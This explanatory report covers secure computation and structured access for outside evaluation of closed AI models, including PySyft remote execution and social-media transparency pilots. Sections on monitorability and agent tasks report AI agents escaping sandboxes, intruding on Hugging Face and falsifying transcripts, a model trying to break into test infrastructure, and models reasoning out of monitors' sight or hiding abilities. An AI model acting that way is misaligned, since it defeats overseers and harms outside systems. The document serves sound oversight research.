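# Secure computation for outside research on closed AI models

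## What is to be shared and what is to be kept secret

In outside research on AI, secure computation means technical methods that let people test and study a company's models and data without receiving copies of them. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their most capable models but keep the models themselves, the training data and the records of customers' conversations on machines they control. Academics, auditors and government institutes want to check the companies' claims, but so far they mostly do so from the outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened an unwelcome result.

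Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a company's unpublished model gives dangerous answers to the evaluator's own unpublished questions about chemical and biological weapons. Neither side will hand over its material to the other. If the evaluator sends its questions through the company's ordinary service, they arrive on the company's computers in readable form and may end up in the training data for the next model. If the company sends the model to the evaluator instead, the evaluator can copy it, and so can anyone who breaks into the evaluator's network.

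OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this kind of exchange, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that one side has to take a risk: either the evaluator reveals its test or the developer reveals its model. The evaluator nearly always takes it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model just to keep a test secret. They propose a method that avoids this choice, which Google piloted on one of its Gemini models in 2026.

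### What the company's asset consists of

A language model turns text into text by passing numbers through a long series of layers, which multiply and add them. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. The company sets them by training the model on data, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Running a trained model on an input is called inference, and the software that does this is called the inference code.

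Each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, that depend on the input. Researchers study them to find out what goes on inside the model. At the end, the model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j) turns the logits z into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. An ordinary customer usually sees only the chosen tokens.

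### What each side guards, and why

*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reviews each side's assets. For the model owner, the organisation that holds the weights and decides who may use them, the weights come first. The whole cost of training goes into producing them, and governments increasingly treat their theft as a matter of national security. The architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers, is worth protecting because better designs save money. One estimate cited in the paper is that algorithmic progress halves the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Inference code reveals much of the same knowledge. Even logits reveal some of it, since an attacker who collects enough of them can work out the width of a model's layers.

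Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain personal information that privacy law forbids the owner to share. Bucknall and colleagues add that companies also keep training data secret to help defend themselves against copyright claims. User logs, which are customers' stored conversations, raise the most serious privacy concerns. Details of safeguards are sensitive because they help people bypass those safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as facts about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

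The evaluator's main asset is its test questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model trained on its test questions to a student who saw the exam beforehand. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

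Audit methods also need to be kept secret, because a company that knows how its model will be measured can optimise for that measure. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier that an auditor will score on its true positive rate. The owner can raise that rate at the expense of everything else, and in the extreme case a filter that flags every message catches all the harmful ones. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and changed their behaviour during it.

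In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings free of the company's editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared exposing trade secrets, which another source said can overlap with the facts a reader needs to judge a model's risk. More than a hundred signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had already asked for full editorial control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much company control over an evaluator's notes or records could also undermine the assessment. Encryption can keep a draft confidential, but only a contract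 or a law can settle who has final say over its content.

### The mutual privacy argument

Bucknall and colleagues turn these lists into a definition of a privacy problem. Let I_M be everything the model owner knows and I_E everything the evaluator knows. The owner wants to hide P_M, a part of I_M, and the evaluator wants to hide P_E, a part of I_E. The evaluator needs R_E, a part of I_M, and the owner needs R_M, a part of I_E. If P_M and R_E overlap, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, and there is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual.

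An evaluator might want weights, logits or a version of the model without safeguards. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the company wants assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and looks after whatever it receives. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, but anyone watching sees the questions, so a company may end up reading them even if it has no interest in them.

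Existing practice protects model owners better than evaluators. Evaluators mostly work through an interface that the owner runs. Some owners promise to keep no record of the traffic, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test responded to this risk by testing OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and holding back the fully private set. Evaluators also have little leverage, because an owner who dislikes the terms can walk away. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that because the companies control the data, the logs and access to the models, they largely dictate what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public gets to read.

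One objection to letting evaluators keep their tests secret is that secret tests are hard for anybody to criticise. Bucknall and colleagues partly accept this and suggest accrediting evaluators, or keeping secret only what is really sensitive. Another objection is that an owner who knows the test can help improve it. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. *Position* proposes giving the evaluator more information about the model instead, even if this wastes some effort. That seems right for test questions, since engineers can explain how to get the best out of their model without seeing the questions. It is a weaker reply for elaborate experiments, where the mistakes tend to be in the method itself.

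### Structured transparency

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous answers needs the model's answers, but not necessarily its weights. If the parties can run the calculation and release only its result, the set of things to be shared no longer overlaps with the set of things to be kept secret.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe this aim in general terms in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Structured transparency means designing an exchange so that each party learns the agreed answer and nothing else. One of their examples is a sniffer dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. They identify three problems that usually make such exchanges difficult. Whoever receives information can copy it. Useful information comes bundled with other information, so a driver who shows a licence to prove their age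 also reveals everything else on it. An overseer appointed to prevent misuse could also misuse what it sees.

They divide the task into five parts and explain them using the example of a letter. Each part has a counterpart when the questions and weights are secret.

Input privacy means that a party can process information it cannot read. Here, a computer processes both the evaluator's questions and the company's model weights, but the company cannot read the questions, the evaluator cannot read the weights, and the computer's owner can read neither.

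Output privacy concerns what the recipient of a result can infer from it. An evaluator that receives only one number, the share of dangerous answers, learns almost nothing about the model's weights, but one that receives the logits for many prompts of its own choosing can begin to reconstruct parts of the model. Outputs can also reveal the evaluator's questions to the company, which could guess most of them if it saw the full text of its model's answers.

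Input verification corresponds to the signature. The evaluator wants proof that the model under test is the one customers use, since the company has a motive to submit a more cautious version. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design. But the company could attach that identifier to a different model, so the evaluator also needs proof that it belongs to the weights being tested. The company may want proof that the evaluator's questions come from the agreed subject area.

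Output verification assures both parties that the score came from the agreed calculation, run on those inputs and no others. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which applies the five parts to AI models, mentions the simplest case this should catch, in which the owner alters the evaluation code before running it.

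Flow governance covers who may change the arrangement by approving code, ordering a second run or sending the result to someone new. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues compare it to a safe with a combination lock, or a deposit box that needs several keys. In practice the owner has usually held a veto. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that in OpenMined's deployments until then the model owner could refuse any research question, and they want legislation as a backstop. They also argue that privacy and trade secrets no longer give owners a conclusive excuse to refuse. That is a strong claim to base on two small demonstrations, and it comes from a Georgetown University centre that OpenMined thanks for early funding and support.

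The appeal of secure computation is clearest in comparison with embedding evaluators inside companies, an alternative that companies took up in autumn 2026. Anthropic, for example, began to give a METR team access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators can follow a hunch, read internal documents and question staff. But according to Reuters, the companies worry that these evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion is to have company employees watch them work. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) argues that secure computation replaces the question of whether to trust a person with the question of whether to answer a particular query. That holds only for queries that somebody can write as a calculation, which excludes questions such as whether a company's managers take safety warnings seriously.

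### Hiding the inputs does not make the result safe

People often confuse input privacy with output privacy, and the mistake can be harmful. In a standard cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. Trask, Messing and colleagues use it to show how two parties can compute on secrets that neither reveals. Even if the method works perfectly, one millionaire could enter false balances and repeat the comparison, halving the possible range of the other's fortune each time. Twenty comparisons would narrow a range of a million dollars to about one dollar.

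The dishonest millionaire in that story learned the secret from the answers. Input privacy held throughout, so stronger encryption would not have helped. Limiting the number of comparisons, which is a matter of output privacy, would have helped, as would input verification, which here means proof that each balance was genuine. A researcher who queries a company's conversation logs is in the same position as the dishonest millionaire, so a scheme for outside research needs one set of tools to protect the calculation and another to control what its results reveal.

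### The tools

In remote execution, researchers send their analysis to where the owner keeps the data or model and get back only the result. They usually write the code against a mock asset, a made-up stand-in with the same format as the real data or model, and the owner reads the code before running it.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* distinguishes hardware from cryptographic protocols as ways to hide the inputs from more than one party. The hardware tool is the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator should not be able to read. In a process called attestation, the chip can sign a report on the software the enclave is running, so that both sides can check the software before they send anything in.

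In secure multi-party computation, several parties follow a protocol to compute a result without revealing their inputs. In a common form, each party splits its input into random-looking pieces and distributes them among the parties, who then exchange messages until they have the answer.

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can decrypt it.

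A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. A company could use one to prove that a score came from a particular set of weights without showing the weights.

An output check is a review or an automatic limit that a result must pass before the researcher receives it. It might block a quotation from a private conversation or a statistic that describes only three people.

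Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result, usually by adding random noise. A number called epsilon sets the limit.

| Tool | What it hides | From whom | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | The data or model | The researcher | The owner, to run the code honestly; the code reviewer, to spot leaks |
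| Secure enclave | Inputs and intermediate values | The machine's operator and the other party | The chip maker, not to collude with the operator; the software inside |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's input | The other parties | Enough of the parties not to pool their pieces |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encrypted data | The machine that calculates | The key holder; the machine, to do the right calculation |
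| Zero-knowledge proof | The prover's secret inputs | Whoever checks the proof | Nobody for the arithmetic; whoever vouches that these are the right inputs |
| Output check | Details that a result would give away | The recipient of the result | The reviewer, or the authors of the automatic rule |
| Differential privacy | Any one person's contribution | Everyone who reads the result | Whoever adds the noise and keeps count of the queries |

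Every tool in the table requires trusting someone, and choosing a tool is largely choosing whom to trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave's protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together. The cryptographic tools require less trust in companies but take more resources to run. Bluemke and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption needs a lot of computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but sends more messages over the network. A tool may also protect only one side. All the zero-knowledge audits that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed were based on the assumption that the model owner could see the whole audit, which would expose the evaluator's questions.

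### What an intermediary can do

An intermediary is a third party that runs or supervises a researcher's access to the owner's model. It can also host the machine, and on ordinary hardware the host can read everything, so both sides must trust it completely. An enclave greatly reduces the host's power. In the scheme of Trask, Messing and colleagues, the host's only special privilege is that it can turn the enclave off.

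A neutral third party can review code. The company may not want the evaluator to see its inference code, and the evaluator may not want the company to see its scoring method, but each might let a neutral engineer check for instructions that would secretly send data out. The third party can also check outputs against a rule that both sides signed in advance, which would make it harder for the company to withhold an embarrassing figure by calling it a trade secret.

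Finally, the intermediary can hold a decryption key. If the owner, the evaluator and the intermediary must act together to decrypt the data, none of them can open it alone. Bluemke and colleagues suggest giving such a role to funding bodies or groups that represent vulnerable people, and opening especially sensitive models to research only when several parties approve.

Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral intermediary with a full view of the evaluation and expect political difficulty because owners would have to give up some of their current control. This arrangement also brings back an overseer who could misuse what they see. An intermediary that holds only one of three keys can leak very little, but it cannot tell when an evaluator's questions go beyond the agreement.

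## Deciding what access a research question needs

The access an evaluator needs to find out how dangerous a model is depends on the exact question. To learn how often customers get a dangerous answer, the evaluator needs the product as sold, with its filters running. To learn what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards, the evaluator needs a version without them, or permission to retrain it. An evaluator who suspects that the model can produce the answers but withholds them during tests will probably want to look at its activations.

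Requesting too much access gives the owner a reason to refuse and creates more ways to leak, while requesting too little leaves a report without the evidence to support its conclusion. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) described the aim as "minimal sufficient access". They classified the kinds of access, checked which ones earlier studies had used most, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that lack of access to relevant models often limits research, and that needs vary greatly between research areas. They recommended a research API, an interface that would let researchers' programs do more with a model than customers' programs can.

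### From the question to the request

The following procedure leads from a question to the least access that will answer it.

1. Write the sentence you hope to publish, including the exact version of the model and whether its filters were on.
2. Work out what observation would prove that sentence wrong.
3. List the operations on the model or data that could produce this observation, and pick the one that reveals least.
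4. Decide what has to leave the owner's machines. A total is often enough, even if the calculation reads everything.
5. Add the background information and the time you need to interpret the result.
6. Try the analysis on a freely available model or a mock asset. Sometimes this answers the question, and then you need no access at all.

The access a research question needs depends largely on whether the researcher wants to show that a flaw exists or that it doesn't. One example proves that a model has a flaw, and anyone who can send prompts may find one. Showing that a flaw is absent is much harder. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) illustrates this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's opinions. An auditor who can only send prompts can try many conversations and report that none looked sycophantic. With access to the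 model's activations, an auditor can also test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to users' politics. This evidence is stronger but still not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

### Why the usual labels are not enough

Casper and colleagues borrowed their terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, and grey-box access lies in between. They added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. They also described "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. Most secure computation designs are meant to provide this last kind of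 access.

Later writers use the same terms differently. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small extra dataset) from ordinary grey-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include it. Charnock and colleagues class the reasoning that a model writes out before answering as black-box, but Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box in their glossary. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper about investigating accidents, grey-box access means access to logs and system prompts but not to the model's internals. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore mean very different things, so a request should name the operations the research needs.

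### The kinds of access

**Sampling outputs.** *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about the actual system, works for any system design, and reduces some of the risks of deeper access. It also supports statistical claims, so if evaluators draw 3,000 prompts at random from a population and see no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers in that population is below about 0.1%. That bound does not apply to attackers' prompts, which are not drawn at random. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can test all possible inputs, and that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off).

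Access to token probabilities lets an evaluator measure the chance of a rare answer without sampling the model many times. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer with probability p = 1/10,000. An evaluator who estimates p by sampling needs about (1 − p)/(0.01p) samples, or a million, to get a standard error of 10% of p. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate p in one pass, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This works only for wordings the evaluator has fixed in advance, and bad advice can take countless forms. Charnock and colleagues cite the gain in precision as a reason to grant access to token probabilities, but these also reveal facts about the model's design.

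**Activations and gradients.** A gradient shows how the output would change if each input number changed slightly, so a search program can follow gradients towards an input that makes the model fail. This is hard to do with text because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers can alter the model's activations instead, and Casper and colleagues argue that this helps find backdoors and deception that are hard to trigger with text. *Structured access* (2022) had already suggested letting outsiders study a model's internals through a cloud interface, and raised the question of whether they should see individual neurons or only whole layers.

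A rule against sharing weights leaves open what an interface for outside researchers may return. Casper and colleagues say that a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, but that the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. They want a process in which the model's owner can object to a particular request and someone adjudicates the dispute.

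**Fine-tuning.** Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator can use the same method to look for dormant abilities. Outsiders can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, as they did through OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5. But an evaluator who only wants to stop the model refusing should first ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. The evaluator then doesn't have to give the company a file of dangerous training examples.

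**Training data.** Some questions are about the data a model was trained on, such as whether it included test questions or how much of the text concerns pathogens. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material others had overlooked. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had told evaluators more about its data than basics such as excluded topics. But many of these questions can be answered with a count, which a researcher can get without reading the data.

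Researchers need usage logs to study what customers do with a model, because they can't learn this by prompting it. For example, they need logs to find out how many people ask the model for medical advice, or what an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) did in the hours before an accident.

A deployed commercial product usually combines a model with input and output filters, and sometimes with a router that chooses among several models. From outside, a tester often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend letting evaluators switch the filters off and see the filters' decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers. To support a claim about what customers experience, researchers still need to test the system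 with everything switched on, and they need some evidence that customers get the same model. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models.

| Access | A study that needs it | A design that could serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling outputs | How often the model answers weapons questions | Ordinary interface; a double-blind evaluation if the questions are secret |
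| Token probabilities | How likely one rare, specified answer is | Scoring code on the owner's machines that returns totals |
| Activations and gradients | Whether the model conceals an ability | Remote experiments, for example with NNsight, a tool for working on the internals of a hosted model |
| Fine-tuning | What the model could do without its safety training | A training service that keeps the new weights on the server |
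| Training data | Whether a test leaked into training | Remote execution of reviewed code, for example with OpenMined's PySyft |
| Usage logs | How many users seek medical advice | Remote execution with output checks and differential privacy |
| Deployed system with filters | Whether the safeguards stop attacks on the real product | Customer interface with filter switches, and attestation of the model version |

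### Why written reasoning is no longer enough

Until recently an evaluator who wanted to know why a model did something could often read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Owners can share this text without exposing any weights. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this text is becoming a weaker guide. They tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found many weakening, some faster than they had expected.

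One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their initial training. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

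An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how little outsiders may have to work with. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after six days on site, investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts. METR judged that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Without a running model, permission to read activations would have been useless. An access agreement should therefore oblige the owner to keep the version under study. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) had already raised this need for older models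 in general.

Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long tasks as agents. So the case for giving researchers access to a model's internals is currently stronger for narrow questions, such as whether the model represents a particular fact, than for explaining what an agent did over a long task.

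### Access levels, background and time

Charnock and colleagues sorted access into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can query the model and its less restricted versions, read its written reasoning and switch filters off. AL2 adds token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning and the filters' results. AL3 adds activations, gradients and detailed information about the training data. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code's wording is vague, but Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as what it calls "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative".

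They consider AL2 clearly within reach because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to handle any that remain. They call it the state of the art because companies have offered parts of it before, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning and token probabilities in 2023, though this does not mean that any evaluator has had all the parts at once on a new model. On AL3, they wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

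The length of access matters as much as its depth. Under the code, evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. More time does not replace deeper access, though. A backdoor is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator with the full dataset.

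Brundage and colleagues define levels of audit by how much confidence each should give. At the lowest level, auditors with a few weeks of API access might report finding no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At the next level, auditors see samples of logs and training data, repeat some of the company's own tests, and can say whether the company followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. Because of these costs, it is worth first writing down the conclusion the research should be able to support, then paying only for the access needed to support it.

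### Needs that fit badly

Secure computation works best when a researcher can write the whole analysis in advance. Someone exploring a model's internals usually cannot, because they look at some activations, notice something odd and change the plan. A morning's work can take months if the owner reviews every step, but if approval is automatic, many individually harmless results may together reveal a secret. Casper and colleagues think that a secure room at the company gives auditors more flexibility than an API, and they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. The room is probably the better choice for exploratory work, although it again requires trusting people.

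Interactive red-teaming, in which a person tries to make the model misbehave, has a similar difficulty. The attacker has to read each reply before writing the next prompt, so a system that releases only a final score is useless to them. An encrypted session could hide the prompts from the owner, but the attacker would see every reply and the owner could not watch for abuse. An automated attacker could run inside the sealed system and report only its success rate. This would lose some human ingenuity, which matters because Casper and colleagues count prompts written or guided by humans among the most effective attacks on language models.

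Long agent tasks often need tools and a network connection, but any connection is also a way out of a sealed system. AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because its staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage. A sealed system would have to block such connections, which would also rule out legitimate tasks that depend on live websites. Copies of a few sites inside the system would be enough for some tests. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient if a task runs overnight.

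Debugging is a more ordinary problem than the others, but it could ruin more studies. When a program crashes, the error message may include the record that caused the crash, so a careful owner will withhold the message and the researcher will learn only that the job failed. Testing on a mock asset catches formatting errors but not problems caused by unexpected features of the real data. Owners could return error codes from a fixed set, or let an intermediary read the full message and explain the fault. They could also share their own working code. Casper and colleagues note that a fine-tuning set-up can take weeks or months of testing to get right, which is longer than most evaluators have with the model.

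### Whether open-weight models make this unnecessary

Anyone can download an open-weight model and do all of this without asking permission, and the best ones are now close to the closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

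Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months on METR's tasks. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

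Even a ten-month gap would not matter for many studies. A researcher who wants to know how language models store facts, or whether a new probe works, should use an open model. Much of the evidence that white-box methods find hidden flaws comes from open models.

The objection fails for claims about a particular closed model. Two models with the same score can differ in their training data, their safeguards and any hidden behaviour. If a company says that its unreleased model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, testing Kimi K3.1 Pro can neither confirm nor refute this. An open model of equal ability may arrive only months after the release. Customers' conversations with a closed model exist only on its provider's machines. Open weights are not enough to settle questions about training data either. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the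 standard definition of open source AI requires.

Findings from open models sometimes carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models. When such an attack works on a closed model, it proves that the model has the flaw. If the attack fails, the closed model may be safe, or it may be vulnerable to a slightly different attack that only someone with access to its internals could find.

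## Sending researchers' code to data they cannot see

Remote execution suits questions with short answers, such as a count or an average, because only the result leaves the owner's machines. The pilots described below all used PySyft, a free Python library that OpenMined maintains.

A company could instead build an interface that answers a fixed list of queries. In a case study on the British government's website, OpenMined objects that the company would control what researchers can ask, and could refuse to add other queries by saying they would be too expensive to build. PySyft accepts any Python program, which gives researchers more freedom but leaves the owner with more to check.

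### How the exchange works

The owner sets up a PySyft server, usually in its own cloud account, and loads a real and a mock version of each asset. A cautious owner can run two servers and keep the real data off the one that outsiders reach, as OpenMined's *Datasets & Assets (.datasets)* describes.

The researcher logs in, reads a description of the data and inspects the mock version. Trying to open the real version produces a permission error. The researcher then writes an analysis and runs it on the mock data until it works. Results from mock data show only that the code runs, and OpenMined's *PySyft* tutorial warns that they are meaningless as answers.

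The researcher then submits a request. According to OpenMined's *Part 3*, it contains the code, the names of the assets the code will read, and a short description of the study's purpose. An input policy restricts the code to those assets, and an output policy can limit how many times the code runs. The server will not run the code until the owner approves the request.

In OpenMined's tutorial *Part 4*, the owner compares the code with its stated purpose, checks it for anything malicious, and runs it on the mock data and then on the real data. The owner approves the request only after seeing the real result, and the researcher then collects the result. This order lets the owner block a result that would expose somebody's private data, but also one that is merely embarrassing.

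### A query from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many documents in a training set mention RSV, a common respiratory virus. The program below adapts the example on the PyPI page for Syft-client, an OpenMined tool that passes jobs and results through cloud storage such as Google Drive, so neither side has to set up a server.

```python
import json
import syft_client as sc

path = sc.resolve_dataset_file_path("training-docs")
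total = matches = 0
with open(path) as f:
    for line in f:
        total += 1
        if "rsv" in json.loads(line)["text"].lower():
            matches += 1

with open("outputs/result.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump({"documents": total, "matches": matches}, f)
```

When the owner runs this code as an approved job, the line that sets the path points to the private file. The numbers in the table are invented.

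| Step | What the researcher sees | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| The owner loads the data | 500 made-up documents and a description | The made-up documents and 200,000 real ones |
| The researcher tests the program | 500 documents, 12 matches | Nothing |
| The researcher submits it | A request awaiting approval | The whole program and its purpose |
| The owner reviews and runs it | Nothing | 200,000 documents, 1,900 matches, and the matching texts if the owner looks them up |
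| The owner releases the result | 200,000 documents, 1,900 matches | The same |

The count is badly wrong, and only the owner can easily find out why. The program looks for the letters "rsv" anywhere in a text, so it also counts every invitation that asks guests to RSVP. The made-up documents were all about medicine and included no invitations, so they did not expose the error. A careful researcher might find 1,900 suspiciously high and send a second program that counts "rsv" only as a separate word, but the owner would have to review that program too.

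### From Twitter's plan to the Christchurch Call

Twitter was probably the first large company to announce plans for this kind of research on its recommendations. Its researchers had found that the platform generally amplified right-leaning content from elected officials more than left-leaning content. Twitter hoped that outsiders would reproduce and extend the work, but they could not do so properly because the company could safely share only aggregate figures. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* set out a plan to let outsiders repeat the study with OpenMined's tools, first on synthetic data and later on the real data. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* acknowledged that the approach still needed testing in realistic conditions.

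A larger project followed in September 2022. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* records that the governments of New Zealand and the United States launched a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft, using OpenMined's technology. The organisers named it the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The Christchurch Call is a group of governments and technology companies that formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Its members had promised to examine whether their algorithms lead people to extremist material.

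Beers and Toner count Twitter among the collaborations in the first phase, which ended on 11 November 2023. But OpenMined's case study lists deployments only at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. None of these accounts reports a finding from Twitter's real data.

Four researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent queries to the two platforms. The first gathered basic statistics, and the others built their studies on them. According to OpenDP, which makes differential privacy software, LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn set the limits itself and required the researchers to add noise to their results.

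Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of recommended videos for the pilot. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), which gives a fuller account of the pilot, says Dailymotion staff approved each query by hand instead of relying on added noise. This conflicts with OpenMined's case study, which describes differential privacy as a requirement for every result.

### What the researchers learned about the platforms

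Technology, finance and law made up two to three times as large a share of LinkedIn posts as of American jobs, while service and government work made up a much smaller share of posts than of jobs. Wagh and colleagues offer this as proof that their method can uncover bias in algorithms, but the comparison does not support that, because office workers probably write more on LinkedIn than cleaners do, whatever the algorithm promotes. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have needed to compare the posts that reached the top of the feed with all the posts that could have.

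They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally each algorithm spread its recommendations across items. The coefficient is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 if a single item gets nearly all of them.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
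| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

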